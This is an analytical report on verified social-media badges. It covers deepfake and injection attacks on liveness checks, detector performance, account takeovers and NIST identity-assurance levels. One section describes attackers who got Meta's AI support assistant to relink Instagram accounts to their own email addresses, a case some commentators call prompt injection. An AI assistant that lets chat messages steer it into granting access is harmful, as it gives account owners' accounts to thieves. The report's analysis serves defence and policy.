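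A product can hold a valid certificate for stopping masks and printed photographs without anyone having tested it against video injected through a substitute camera. The usual international standard for testing liveness checks doesn't cover this kind of injection (Firc, Drtil and colleagues, *Not All Challenges Are Equal*, 2026). A separate European specification does (*Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks*, 2026).

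In 2022 Penn State announced what it called the first systematic study of the security of facial liveness checks in real-world settings. The study tested six leading commercial services with deepfakes. According to the summary in *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks*, a single photograph of the victim could be enough to make an animated face that got past representative products. Vendors have had four years to respond, so the result is better evidence of what was possible in 2022 than of how products perform today.

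### What the available tools can do

The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) surveyed 17 face-swapping tools and eight camera-injection tools that attackers discuss and advertise, collected from darknet forums, Telegram channels and other social media between July 2024 and April 2025. Five of the face-swapping tools could work in real time, and three of those could also feed the result into a live check. Six of the 17 preserved subtle expressions well. Only two had improved methods for difficult lighting, and those worked mainly on still or pre-recorded material. About 11 of the 17 were aimed at entertainment and social media rather than at crime.

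The executive summary states that some tools "already deliver real-time, high-fidelity impersonation". According to the section on face-swapping tools, its findings rest solely on the tools' documentation and websites, not on tests. The figures of five and three therefore count what developers say their products do. Developers have an obvious reason to exaggerate, though one who sells to film-makers may also leave out a criminal use.

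The evidence on camera injection is somewhat firmer because the researchers did some testing, though not against every commercial identity check. Most of these tools had trouble staying in sync with unpredictable instructions. The World Economic Forum judged that most would have limited success against modern systems that use such instructions and check whether the device's software is intact. The paid tools cost from about $10 to $3,000.

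These findings are reassuring but old. The sample closed in April 2025, some 20 months ago, and the study warned that rapid improvement could soon make attacks easier. It also covered only a small part of the market. The study is useful for understanding how the parts of an attack fit together, but it is a poor guide to how often an attack would succeed at the end of 2026.

### Where the reference picture comes from

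A successful face comparison shows only that the applicant's face resembles the reference picture, so its value depends heavily on who supplied that picture. The portrait on a genuine government ID, such as Meta required for its paid badge in 2024, comes from outside the account, so an impostor can't change it and has to produce that particular face.

The outside record helps only if the document check can tell a real document from a forged one. This was the weakest step in the DHS tests, which used identity documents from Maryland and California, along with fraudulent ones supplied with the help of DHS's own investigators. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that five of the seven systems accepted too many fraudulent documents. One system that rejected just 0.6% of genuine documents accepted 13.8% of the fraudulent ones.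 Another rejected more than 97% of genuine documents and still accepted over 10% of the fraudulent ones. If a system accepts a forged licence with a generated portrait, the provider then compares two pictures that both came from the applicant.

In Facebook Verified's published design, Meta compares the video selfie with photos already on the profile, not with an outside record. How well this works depends on the kind of fake profile.

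If a man fills his profile with a stranger's holiday pictures and records his own face for the check, the comparison fails and he gets no badge. The check should be quite good at stopping this old and simple deception. If he instead generates a video of the stranger's face, the comparison should succeed, and Meta would have to recognise the video as a fake.

Ida Kroll is an easier case for the attacker because Pratt doesn't have to imitate a face that somebody else chose. He generated her profile photos and can use the same generator to make her video selfie. Comparing the selfie with the photos would add almost no assurance, since two outputs of one generator should match. Users would then see a badge indicating that a real person is behind the profile, which is true of Pratt, although the face in the photos belongs to nobody.

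That is an inference from the design Meta has described, and Meta may do more than it describes. Its screening for inauthentic behaviour could catch profiles made in bulk, and pictures that friends posted years before good generators existed are close to an outside record. But Meta has not said whether it gives such pictures more weight, or how it decides whether a video selfie is live. Nobody appears to have published an independent test of Facebook Verified. With Meta's permission, researchers could submit profiles with entirely generated photos and videos and count how many receive the badge. The results will matter more as the scheme grows. Meta started in selected markets and plans to expand worldwide and show the badge on posts in the Feed.

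### How well do commercial liveness checks work?

When the face comparison offers no protection, much depends on the liveness check. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that the last phase of the DHS programme tested six active and 12 passive systems. Three active systems but only one passive system kept the share of accepted attacks below the department's threshold. One of those three active systems accepted no attacks, but it rejected about 6% of genuine users.

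The best passive system, from Paravision, accepted 1.7% of attacks, rejected fewer than 0.5% of genuine users and took 2.3 seconds. The leading active system, from Idemia Public Security, accepted 3.3% of attacks, rejected 4.8% of genuine users and took an average of 23 seconds per transaction. An active check is therefore not necessarily stronger. DHS published the results without vendors' names. These two companies chose to identify themselves, but a platform that buys another tested system can't look up its score.

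These tests used only presentation attacks, so even the good results don't show whether the products can detect injected video. The tests are still the best independent evidence available on commercial products, and they suggest that the choice of vendor matters far more than whether a platform has a liveness check at all.

Wrongly rejecting genuine people is also part of the security problem. Howard and colleagues, who work for DHS and a laboratory run by the contractor SAIC, tested nine commercial passive systems on real faces only. In September 2024 they photographed 634 paid volunteers with three models of smartphone. The vendors had set their systems to reject about 1% of genuine users, and the researchers considered a system acceptable if it rejected less than 3% on every phone.

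Seven of the nine systems passed in office lighting with a member of staff guiding the volunteers. Four passed when volunteers took their own pictures with an automatic capture app, and only one passed in dim light. One system that rejected almost nobody in the office rejected 66% of people in dim light on one of the phones. Using a statistical model to average across systems, Howard and colleagues estimate that a typical error rate of 1.4% in office light would rise to 2.8% with automatic capture and 5.4% in dim light. The light in the automatic test was also warmer and came more from the front, so the automation may not account for the whole difference.

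Applicants for a badge take their own selfies, often in poor light, so their photos are closer to those from the study's two harder conditions than to those from the office. A company that turns away one honest customer in 20 has a strong commercial reason to loosen its thresholds. The study included no attacks, so it can't show how many more fakes would get through as a result, but loosening the threshold in the same system won't reduce the number of fakes accepted.

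### Live face swaps against a checking system

Firc and colleagues tested the attack that the DHS programme left out. At Brno University of Technology, they ran 108 live sessions with six volunteers, who appeared as themselves in 36. In the other 72, the researchers used one of two face-swapping programs to give the volunteers someone else's face, and fed the result into the check in place of the camera picture. For the check, volunteers had to hold still for two seconds and then perform a random series of actions, such as turning the head, smiling or covering part of the face.

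The researchers measured how well a detector separated fakes from genuine sessions using AUC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine session. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The same detector, which had never trained on either program's output, scored 0.878 while the volunteers sat still and averaged 0.988 across the actions. Movement seems to cause errors in a face swap that may not show when the face is still.

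Head turns had some of the highest detection scores, while smiles and other expressions brought no clear improvement. Covering part of the face made detection worse against one of the programs, lowering the AUC from 0.910 to 0.840. That program has a feature for objects in front of the face, which may explain the result, but the researchers didn't run it with the feature turned off. A platform that chose its instructions a few years ago may be asking for actions that current programs handle well.

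All six volunteers also took longer to satisfy the check when they used a face swap, by a median of one second. Timing alone distinguished swapped faces from real ones only modestly well, with an AUC of 0.732. The delay partly reflects how long the attacker's computer takes to generate the image, so faster hardware would probably shorten it.

The complete system accepted two of the 72 attacks (2.8%) and rejected four of the 36 genuine sessions (11.1%). With so few sessions, the true rate of accepted attacks could easily be nearly 10%. The volunteers all came from one broad ethnic group, and the researchers left out sessions that ran out of time, which probably included failures by both attackers and genuine users. Firc and colleagues call the work a proof of concept. It is decent evidence that random movements help against live face swaps, but only a rough indication of how often a real attacker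 would succeed.

Some commercial products have done better in formal tests. InsiderPH's *iProov sets benchmark in fight vs AI deepfakes* (2026) reports that iProov, a London biometrics company, passed a demanding certification for injection detection, and that its product blocked every injection attempt an independent laboratory made. The company announced the result itself, and vendors have no reason to publicise the tests they fail. A certificate also covers only the attacks the laboratory had at the time. Still, the testing was independent, so the result is a good reason to doubt that injected video defeats every liveness check.

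### Deepfake detectors on unfamiliar material

When injected video arrives without obvious signs of tampering, a provider may have only the images to examine. It then needs a deepfake detector, software that looks for traces of generation in those images. Developers train these detectors on examples, but an attacker can use a generator whose output was not among them.

In *Fit for Purpose?* (2025), Lin, Lin and colleagues at Purdue University tested academic, government and commercial detectors on 232 images and 173 videos that had circulated on social media, most of them political deepfakes. The best AUC among the academic and government detectors was about 0.75 for images and 0.74 for video. The highest accuracy among commercial tools was 93.5% for images and 77.3% for video.

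Even the video figure makes the tools look better than they are. Most of the sample was fake, so a program that called everything fake would have scored about 86% on the images and 81.5% on the videos. Four of the nine commercial image tools beat that, and none of the three video tools did. Most applicants in an identity check are presumably genuine, so a tool that scored well only because it called everything fake would be unusable.

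The Purdue study did not test liveness checks, though some coverage doesn't make that clear. Its political clips may show a crowd, a flag or a badly compressed speech, whereas a verification selfie shows one face, close up, at a known moment. Incode, whose identity-platform customers include TikTok, cites the study as independent validation and claims the highest accuracy among commercial tools. Its tool was the most accurate of the three commercial tools tested on video. On images, another company's tool was more accurate, though Incode's let through the smallest share of fakes. Lin and colleagues also reported an AUC of 0.45 for Incode's tool on video, slightly worse than guessing. Because Incode designed the tool for identity verification, the political clips may understate its performance, but they also can't validate its use on selfies.

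General-purpose AI models did surprisingly well in the same test, and OpenAI's GPT-5 had the best AUC on video, at 0.85. These models can search the web, where they may find fact-checks of well-known political fakes, but they won't find any for a selfie that an applicant generated that morning.

Other work suggests that the weakness is general. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) summarises a benchmark of deepfakes collected from social media in 2024, on which open-source detectors lost roughly half their AUC and no commercial system reached 90% accuracy. *PairCLIP-SWA* (2026) reports that, in the laboratory too, detectors that are almost perfect on one family of fakes get much worse when the generator, the compression or the recording conditions change. Test scores can also be a poor guide to choosing a detector. In one of the paper's own training runs, the version with the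 best validation score made twice as many errors on new material as the version with the worst.

*Robust and Calibrated Detection of Authentic Multimedia Content* (2025) found that existing detectors had a strong tendency to classify unfamiliar images as real. A social network that wants to avoid labelling honest photographs as fake can tolerate this fault, but it is the worst one for an identity check, because the detector would accept new kinds of fake. When fake images were altered in the same experiments in ways too small for people to see, the accuracy of several detectors fell to zero. A detector is a useful extra signal in a remote check, but a platform that relied on one alone would be vulnerable to fakes from newer generators.

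### How many attacks succeed?

Most of the large numbers that security companies publish about deepfakes are counts of attempts. The most detailed case comes from Group-IB, a cybersecurity company that sells fraud protection. In *Weaponized AI* (2026), Group-IB reports that it helped one unnamed financial institution identify 8,065 attempts to pass the institution's remote check with deepfake photos in loan applications. Group-IB found 5,702 fraudulent accounts and traced activity to 88 devices.

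The numbers don't give a success rate. Group-IB doesn't say how many of the 5,702 accounts had already passed the check when it found them, or how many led to a loan. It also can't count the most successful attempts, which nobody detected. The dates are uncertain too, because the white paper places all 8,065 attempts between January and August 2025 but then says that 1,618 of them took place in the last four months of 2024.

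Group-IB credits its own product with stopping the growth of the attacks. It introduced new detection rules at the end of November 2024, and the number of newly seen devices fell from 64 that month to two in December. But its other figures suggest that attempts rose from about 400 a month to about 800, if 1,618 attempts came before January and the rest in the eight months after. The drop in new devices may mean that some attackers gave up, or that the remaining attackers used each device more heavily or had learned to hide new devices.

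An attacker who can retry can still get in when each attempt has a low chance of success. At the 2.8% success rate that Firc and colleagues measured, 25 independent attempts would give about an even chance of at least one success. Group-IB's figures work out at roughly 90 attempts per device, if the attempts and the devices belong to the same period. Limiting retries and linking applications from the same device may therefore help a provider as much as buying a slightly better detector.

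The growth rates that vendors announce are even harder to interpret. Entrust's *Deepfakes, Social Engineering, and Injection Attacks on the Rise* (2025) reports that injection attacks rose 40% in a year and links deepfakes to one in five biometric fraud attempts. The Paypers' *iProov's 2026 Threat Intelligence Report flags surge in AI-driven identity attacks* relays a 741% rise in injection attacks on Apple's mobile devices. Both could be accurate, since the companies have different customers and count different things. A vendor that improves its detection will also record more attacks, even if attackers do nothing new. A large percentage increase can also start from a small base. Group-IB found that the number of usernames advertising deepfake services for KYC fraud grew by 233% in a year, from 15 to 50.

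In the best-known deepfake fraud, a finance worker in Hong Kong transferred $25 million after a video call with a fake chief financial officer. Firc and colleagues and Group-IB both cite this fraud, and Group-IB adds that the other people on the call were fake too. The case is good evidence that generated faces can fool a person in a meeting, but it doesn't show that they can pass a remote identity check, because the fraudsters faced no document check or liveness test.

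## How can a badge mislead after a real person has passed the check?

Even a platform that caught every forged face would have some misleading badges, because it checks the applicant on one day. Users then see the account, often for years, with whatever name, face and posts its controller chooses. The person who passed the check may show a face that isn't theirs, lose or sell the account, or rebuild the profile after getting the badge.

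### A real creator and a generated soldier

In March 2026 the Instagram account @jessicaa.foster had a million followers. Its pictures showed a woman in military uniform beside Donald Trump, Lionel Messi and Cristiano Ronaldo. Silverman and Mantzarlis (2026), in *Briefing*, reported that the woman was AI-generated and that the account did not disclose this. The account was one of ten, with nearly three million followers in total, that used faked celebrity pictures to attract people and then directed them to paid adult content.

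Accounts of this kind usually sell through Fanvue, a subscription site that allows synthetic content. This one had a page on OnlyFans, a competitor with stricter rules on AI. When asked whether it knew about the synthetic images, OnlyFans replied that the page belonged to an ID-verified creator. The woman in the page's photos appeared to be real, but she hid her face in all of them. Silverman and Mantzarlis concluded that a real woman was apparently using a generated face to attract customers.

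If OnlyFans did its check properly, the claims of identity and humanness were true of its own page, because the company knew of a real person who was responsible for it. The claim of likeness was false on Instagram, where the face belonged to no real person. The photos on OnlyFans showed no face to compare with the creator's, so nobody could test the claim there, and it isn't certain that the woman in them was the person who had shown her ID. The uniform implied a tie to an army, and neither company is known to have checked that claim of authority. It is also unknown whether the creator ran some of the other nine accounts or still controlled this one.

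OnlyFans did the ID check, and Silverman and Mantzarlis mention no badge on the Instagram account. The case is therefore good evidence that someone can pass a genuine identity check and still present a false face, but not that Instagram had vouched for the face. It also suggests why such accounts are hard to catch. OnlyFans knew who the person was but didn't display a face, and Instagram, where the face appeared, had no evident reason to know who was behind it. Either company would have needed the other's information to see the mismatch.

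After an earlier report by Indicator, the publication behind *Briefing*, Meta removed synthetic influencers that had posted fake celebrity photos, but it left up many others whose operators had not labelled them. Nine of the ten new accounts were still online when Silverman and Mantzarlis published.

### The Instagram takeovers of 2026

The @jessicaa.foster persona was false while its creator apparently controlled the account. In an account takeover, the profile may be entirely accurate until someone else gains access.

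In March 2026 Meta gave Facebook and Instagram users an AI support assistant that could help them recover accounts. Hackers soon found a way to misuse it, which Krebs on Security (2026) describes from a video they posted on Telegram. The attacker used a VPN, which disguises a computer's location, to appear to be near the victim's home town. He then requested a password reset and asked the assistant to link the account to a new email address. The assistant sent that address a code, which let him choose a new password.

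The victims included the Obama White House account, the cosmetics chain Sephora and the most senior enlisted member of the US Space Force. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, says the company discovered the flaw on 31 May and switched the assistant off the same day. By then the hacks had been going on for about six weeks, according to a Maine filing cited in this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*. Meta notified at least 20,225 people. In its letter, Meta calls the Nebraska count of 37 an upper bound because some owners may have reset their own passwords, and the same presumably applies to the total.

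Meta has not said how many of these accounts had badges. The hijacking of the Obama White House account was easy to notice because the attackers posted pro-Iranian images. An attacker who left the profile alone and messaged its followers privately would have been much harder to spot, and would have benefited from any badge until the owner recovered the account.

The hackers said their method failed on accounts with multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof at login, such as a code sent to the owner's phone. Meta's letter likewise states that an attacker could log in only where the owner had not turned on MFA. But The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* states that the attack bypassed MFA entirely, and CPO Magazine reports the same complaint from some victims. Meta's count doesn't resolve the disagreement, because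 it includes only accounts without MFA.

The hackers' own word is fairly persuasive, since people showing off an exploit have little reason to understate it. The two versions may also be compatible, because an attacker could have obtained a new password without a second factor and then been unable to log in with it. MFA probably stopped most of these attacks, though perhaps not all.

A more alarming but less well-supported claim is that attackers got past Instagram's demands for further proof of identity by feeding the victim's public photos to an AI video generator and submitting the resulting selfie clip. The Decoder takes this from a single blog, The CyberSec Guru. Malwarebytes' *Meta’s AI support bot happily handed Instagram accounts to hackers* (2026) repeats it with the word "apparently", and Meta's letter does not mention selfie checks. Laboratory tests of face swaps make the claim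 plausible, but it remains second-hand.

### Selling and renting an account

The takeovers also showed that there is a market for accounts. Hackers advertised stolen usernames in the same Telegram channels where they shared the method, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*. The most valuable were short names or common words, which early users had registered. The Decoder puts the price of such names in six figures and reports that two of the stolen ones were together worth more than $1 million. Malwarebytes gives a lower figure of thousands of dollars. Many of these values come from sellers or market watchers, and an asking price doesn't show that anyone paid it.

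These prices are for usernames, and none of the reports separates out how much a badge adds. SecurityWeek says that many high-profile accounts were reportedly sold on the dark web, but not which of them had badges. There is therefore decent evidence of a trade in desirable usernames, but little of a trade in badges and even less of rental.

Platforms' rules offer limited protection against the sale of verified accounts. Instagram told holders of its older badge that they could not change their username or transfer the verification to a different account. A seller can still hand over the whole account with the badge on it, and the username rule makes the purchase less attractive only to buyers who want a different name.

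A synthetic persona is probably easier to sell than a real presenter's account, because the buyer of a persona such as "Ida Kroll" would also get the settings that generate her face.

Renting may be harder to detect than selling. Suppose Colin Pratt doesn't give the account away but charges supplement companies a weekly fee to post through it. He is still available, so if the platform asks for a new selfie, he takes one and passes. The platform would have to notice that strangers are writing the posts, and many honest organisations also let several people share an account. (People can lend or sell personhood credentials in much the same way.)

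### What happens when the profile changes

Whoever controls a verified account can also keep it and change the profile details shown beside the badge. Most platforms have a rule about this, but they differ in which changes it covers.

| Badge | Change covered | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| X, blue | Photo, display name or handle | X suspends the tick until staff have reviewed the account, and allows no further changes in the meantime |
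| Meta's paid badge, 2024 terms | Username or date of birth | The holder must apply again |
| Meta's paid badge, 2026 terms | Details such as the name, if they no longer match what the holder uploaded | Meta may remove the badge; the holder may be able to verify again |
| YouTube | Channel name, but not handle | The channel loses the badge and the owner must reapply |
| LinkedIn | Name, or the employer's settings | The member may have to verify again |
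| Facebook Verified | None announced | None announced |

X's rule is the broadest in the table and the only one that mentions the photo. But the new review is only as strong as the original, for which X requires no identity document.

Meta currently says it may remove a paid badge when profile details stop matching "what you uploaded". But someone who qualified through activity alone may have uploaded nothing, so if they later changed their profile name, Meta would have no document to compare it with.

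YouTube's *Verification badges on channels* ties the badge to the channel's name, which is sensible because the badge appears beside the name. The LinkedIn rule in the table is less certain than the others because it comes from a vendor's guide, SocialBee's *How to get verified on LinkedIn and build credibility*.

Facebook Verified is the most exposed to a change of photo. MacRumors' *Meta Launches Free 'Facebook Verified' Badge to Confirm Real Users* (2026) describes the selfie as a one-time check. A man could pass it with honest pictures of himself and replace them a week later with generated portraits of someone younger. Meta compared his face with the original photos, so replacing them removes the basis for the badge. Meta may have an unannounced safeguard against this. If not, it could easily add one by hiding the badge after a change of profile photo until the user records a new selfie.

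None of these rules covers an ordinary change of subject. A cook with 100,000 subscribers could earn YouTube's badge and then switch to investment advice under the same name. The badge would still be accurate, because YouTube asserts only that this is the official channel of the person it claims to represent. Viewers would be wrong to take it as a sign that he understands investments. It would be wrong to remove the badge just because he changed subject, but a sudden change can also mean that somebody else has the password, so a platform could reasonably check again who controls the channel.

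### How much would re-checking catch?

Checking again whenever the name or photo changes is cheap, but neither a quiet takeover nor a handover like Pratt's would trigger it.

Platforms could instead re-check everyone from time to time, but this would mostly burden honest users. Suppose a platform asks a million badge holders for a new selfie each year, and one account in a thousand has changed hands. Howard and colleagues estimated that a typical liveness system rejects 5.4% of genuine users in dim light. At that rate, the platform would turn away about 54,000 rightful holders while trying to catch 1,000 people who had taken over accounts, some of whom would pass with a generated face. A failed re-check would therefore be far more likely to come from a rightful holder in poor light than from someone who had taken over the account, so the platform should offer another attempt before it removes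 anything.

A better approach is to ask for a new selfie only when account changes resemble a takeover. A new device, a new email address and a new password are each innocent alone, but together within an hour they look suspicious. Checking only then would trouble fewer people, and a higher share of the checks would find real transfers. The platform could also hide the badge until the check was complete, so that an intruder couldn't benefit from it in the meantime. If the platform compares the new selfie with public profile photos, an attacker can use those same photos to make a fake, as The CyberSec Guru says happened at Instagram. A picture from the original check, which outsiders have never seen, would be safer, although keeping it would reduce the user's privacy.

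Even a perfect comparison with the original applicant would not have exposed @jessicaa.foster. If the woman who passed the OnlyFans check still runs the page, she would pass again. This kind of re-check can show that the same person still runs an account, but not that she is the person in its pictures.

### Strong login and protected recovery

There is good evidence that strong login protects against takeovers. According to Krebs on Security, even a code sent by text message, the weakest form of MFA that Instagram offers, would probably have blocked the attack, though it recommends stronger forms such as a passkey or a physical security key. The obvious policy is to require MFA of every badge holder, since a badge makes an account more useful to a thief. YouTube already requires two-step verification from channels that apply. Instagram required it under earlier terms for Meta's paid badge,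 so subscribers who kept it on should have been relatively safe in May. Meta's current list of eligibility requirements for the badge does not include it, though Meta notes that the list is incomplete. X asks for a confirmed phone number, which is not the same as asking for a code at each new login.

Strong login doesn't stop an owner from handing the account over. Pratt can read the code out to his acquaintance over the phone. A passkey stored on Pratt's own device would make this more awkward, because he might have to lend the device or enrol his acquaintance's, which would leave a trace for the platform to examine.

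It also fails if people can bypass it through account recovery. Every platform needs some way to readmit users who have lost their password, and an attacker will try that route if the login is well protected. Commentators disagree about what went wrong at Meta. The Decoder treats the attack as a case of prompt injection, in which text from a user leads a language model to misuse its powers. Ian Goldin of Black Lotus Labs, quoted by Krebs on Security, compares it to attackers talking human support staff into granting access. In its letter, Meta maintains that the assistant worked as intended and that the fault was in separate code, which should have rejected an email address that did not match the account.

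Meta has an interest in describing the failure as an ordinary bug, but the remedy is much the same whether or not that description is right. The system behind the assistant should use a fixed rule, which no chat message can change, to decide whether to send a reset link. Meta has promised to add such a check on email addresses before it relaunches the tool. The Decoder suggests also sending a confirmation to the original address or a notification to a device the owner has already used.

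Strict recovery rules can shut out the people they are meant to protect, because an owner who has lost both the phone and the old email address cannot confirm anything. This is a common complaint. A letter from state attorneys general, published by their national association, NAAG (2024), reports that complaints to New York about takeovers on Meta's platforms rose from 73 in 2019 to 783 in 2023. Annoyance and publicity also affect the number of complaints, but they probably do not fully explain a tenfold increase. The letter quotes a business owner who got no answer from the company's help forms. Victims in 2026 told 404 Media, in *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, that they had no way to reach a human.

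A waiting period might be a fair compromise. When someone asks to recover an account, the platform would notify every known address and device, wait a few days, and hide the badge in the meantime. This would delay a rightful owner, but it would also deprive a thief of the advantage of surprise, which mattered a great deal in May, when stolen usernames changed hands within minutes.

### Instagram's label for AI-generated profiles

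None of these measures helps when the account's controller is legitimate but the face is invented. Instagram has chosen to address that problem through disclosure. In May 2026 it introduced an optional "AI creator" label, which users could easily take to mean a human who makes things with AI. On 31 August it announced a new name for the label, "AI-generated profile", and a penalty for accounts that feature an AI-generated person without disclosing it.

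According to Net Influencer's *Instagram to Limit the Reach of Unlabeled AI-Generated Profiles*, when Instagram detects an unlabelled AI-generated profile, it notifies the controller and stops recommending the account in places such as Reels and Explore. The controller can regain eligibility by adding the label or winning an appeal. Controllers who add the label voluntarily keep their normal reach. People who only use AI to edit photos or write captions don't need it. TechRepublic's *Instagram Cracks Down on AI Influencers That Pretend to Be Real* (2026) reports that the label also appears beside individual posts that carry no other sign of AI, so users may see it without opening the profile. That is an advantage over the words "fan page" in a biography, which several journalists missed in the Mia Goth case.

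On 2 December Meta extended the approach to individual posts. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* that Instagram and Facebook will limit the reach of unlabeled, realistic AI-generated images, video and audio, and stop recommending accounts that repeatedly post them. Facebook also gets its own label, "AI-generated Page".

The label corrects the false impression @jessicaa.foster gave that the woman in the picture exists. It does not identify who controls the account, which a platform can verify separately. The same label would suit Ida Kroll. Net Influencer mentions a New York Times investigation that identified hundreds of AI-generated doctors, healers and wellness figures who promoted supplements or made health claims.

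Losing recommendations is a weaker penalty than it may look. It makes new followers harder to find, which hurts a growing account, but an account that already has a million can keep posting and selling to them. The penalty is also least effective at encouraging disclosure where the business depends on deception. A brand loses little by disclosing that its mascot is virtual, but someone running a persona that sells the illusion of a real woman may prefer a smaller audience that still believes in her.

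TechSpot's *Instagram is making it harder for AI-generated personas to pass themselves off* (2026) points out that the system relies on honest controllers or on Meta's ability to recognise AI content, and that Meta admits people can remove the technical markers it looks for. A profile with hundreds of pictures gives a detector more evidence than a single selfie, so Instagram may do better than tests on individual portraits suggest. But it will also wrongly flag some real people, who will lose part of their audience until they win an appeal. Instagram concedes this, and Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*, expects December's stricter enforcement to produce more false positives. Meta could settle much of the doubt by publishing how many profiles it has restricted and how many appeals succeeded.

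An account could also carry both a verified badge and an "AI-generated profile" label, which might confuse users. Some would probably take the badge to mean that Instagram had approved the persona. A single label that names the controller, such as "AI-generated presenter, run by Fennick", would be clearer than two separate marks.

### Pseudonyms and characters that deceive nobody

Many people have good reasons not to show their legal name or face, and remedies that require both would harm them. CX Network's *Founder of Huddle CX takes on LinkedIn over automated verification process* describes the case of Natalie Calvert, founder of the consultancy HuddleCX, who works under a name that differs from her legal one. She spent nearly six months trying to get a badge from LinkedIn, whose automated system compares profiles with government ID and makes no allowance for names that differ. A platform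 could check her passport in private, ask for evidence that clients know her by her professional name, and then verify that name.

The creator on OnlyFans may have had a stronger reason to conceal her identity, because women who sell sexual images can face harassment if strangers learn who they are. She deceived people by presenting a generated face, a military career and famous friends as her own, not by cropping her real face out of the photographs. She could have kept her privacy, and even the invented face, by labelling that face as generated.

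Pseudonyms can also protect people who deserve less sympathy. Silverman and Mantzarlis mention an investigation into a real German doctor who used a pseudonym to flood social media with AI-generated health material and sell books. He escaped professional embarrassment because readers could not connect the material with him. A platform that checked his documents would have found a genuine doctor, and a badge might have made the material more persuasive. When someone gives health advice under a pseudonym, a platform can reasonably ask for more than proof that they are a real person. It could verify their qualification without publishing their name, and refuse a badge to a profile that claims a qualification its controller lacks.

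Openly fictional characters need less scrutiny. Nobody is misled by a cartoon tiger that advertises cereal, so to badge its account, a platform need only confirm that the cereal company runs it. Ida Kroll's account could be treated the same way if her profile said that she was a character created for Fennick. The profile would also have to stop calling her a dietitian in a way that leads people to think a qualified person has looked at their questions.

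## What do identity-assurance levels require, and which failures would each stop?

A platform that wants firmer evidence about who runs an account like Ida Kroll's can use the assurance levels that governments publish, which grade how much confidence an identity-proofing process gives. NIST defines three levels, IAL1 to IAL3, and below them a category called "no identity proofing", in which a service need not link the account to any real person. Facebook Verified, as Meta has described it, would fall into that category, because the user submits a video selfie but no evidence of a name.

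The levels apply only to natural persons, so even IAL3 would not show that Colin Pratt may speak for Fennick.

### Fair, strong and superior evidence

NIST sorts identity evidence into three grades, and the levels differ partly in which grades they accept. Fair evidence comes from an issuer that follows formal procedures to confirm its customers' identities, as banks and mobile phone companies do. It must include a name, but a facial image is optional. Strong evidence must include a facial image or another biometric, and its issuer must follow written procedures under regular outside oversight. Superior evidence must also contain data that the issuer has signed cryptographically, and the issuer's staff must have attended the session in which the holder enrolled.

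A passport with a chip counts as superior evidence only if the provider checks the chip's digital signature. If Pratt just photographs the page with his picture, Temoshok and colleagues allow the provider to count the passport as strong at best. Whether the passport is enough for a higher level can therefore depend on how the provider reads it.

### What a provider must do at each level

| | IAL1 | IAL2 | IAL3 |
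|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Remote or on-site, with or without an agent | As IAL1 | On-site, with a trained agent |
| Evidence | One piece, fair or better | One fair and one strong, two strong, or one superior | As IAL2 |
| Link between evidence and applicant | Code, small payment, login to a related account, or face comparison | Similar methods under tighter rules; face comparison still optional | Comparison of the face or another biometric; the provider also keeps a biometric sample |
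| Attacks it is meant to limit | Automated mass enrolment, synthetic identities, use of stolen personal data | Also targeted attacks, simple forgeries, stolen documents and social engineering | Also skilled forgery, more advanced social engineering, and applicants who later deny having enrolled |

At IAL1, the provider checks one piece of evidence and compares all the core attributes, such as name and date of birth, with reliable records. It must then confirm that the evidence belongs to the applicant, and a code sent to an associated phone number is enough. This makes bulk fraud harder, because someone with 10,000 stolen names would also need access to 10,000 phones, bank accounts or similar.

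At IAL2, Pratt's photographed passport would no longer be enough by itself, and he would have to add something else, such as his mobile phone account, or let the provider read the passport's chip. In a remote check, the provider must also verify that he owns every item he presents, so a thief who has only the passport should fail.

An IAL2 check does not have to include a selfie. A provider can compare faces with software or have a trained agent compare them by eye. It can also verify applicants without comparing faces, either by posting a code to an address it has validated with an authoritative source or by asking the applicant to unlock a signed digital credential. Temoshok and colleagues consider posted codes a reasonable deterrent to mass fraud because they slow attackers down, but acknowledge that relatives and close associates can intercept them.

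A platform that asked only for "IAL2" might therefore learn nothing about the controller's face. NIST requires providers that offer several methods to record which one they used and make this available to the relying party, the service that accepts the result. A platform that wants to compare a profile picture with the controller's face should require a method that uses the face.

IAL3 accepts the same evidence as IAL2 but requires the applicant to attend in person, at a place and using equipment that the provider controls. A trained agent must supervise the session, either in the same room or by video link to the provider's kiosk. The agent checks for materials such as putty or glue when taking the biometric sample. The provider also enrols or hands over the first authenticator, such as a security key, during an attended session.

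Much of the extra protection comes from the provider's control of the camera, as the kiosk option shows. An agent watching through a kiosk may be no better at spotting a generated face than one on an ordinary video call, but the applicant can't replace the kiosk's camera with software on his own phone. To inject a fake, he would have to tamper with a machine that the provider must protect and regularly inspect.

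At every level, the provider must check death records and notify the applicant at a validated address after proofing. The notice explains how to dispute the enrolment. If someone enrols with Pratt's stolen documents, Pratt may find out from this notice, unless the thief also controls his phone or post.

### The error rates NIST allows

NIST sets numerical limits for software that compares faces, looks for fakes or examines documents. These limits are the same at every assurance level where a provider uses the software.

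| Error | Limit |
|---|---|
| False match: accepting a different person's face | 1 in 10,000 comparisons |
| False non-match: rejecting the right person's face | 1 in 100 comparisons |
| Accepting a presentation attack in a remote check | Under 7% of attacks |
| Accepting a fraudulent document from its image | 10% of fraudulent documents |
| Rejecting a genuine document from its image | 10% of genuine documents |

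The limit on false matches protects against a thief who shows his own face with someone else's passport. If he tried 10,000 randomly chosen stolen passports, he could expect about one match. A thief who can choose a passport whose owner resembles him will match more often.

NIST also requires that a system perform no more than 25% worse for any sex, age group or skin tone than for the whole population. For example, a system that wrongly rejects 0.6% of all applicants may wrongly reject no more than 0.75% of any one group.

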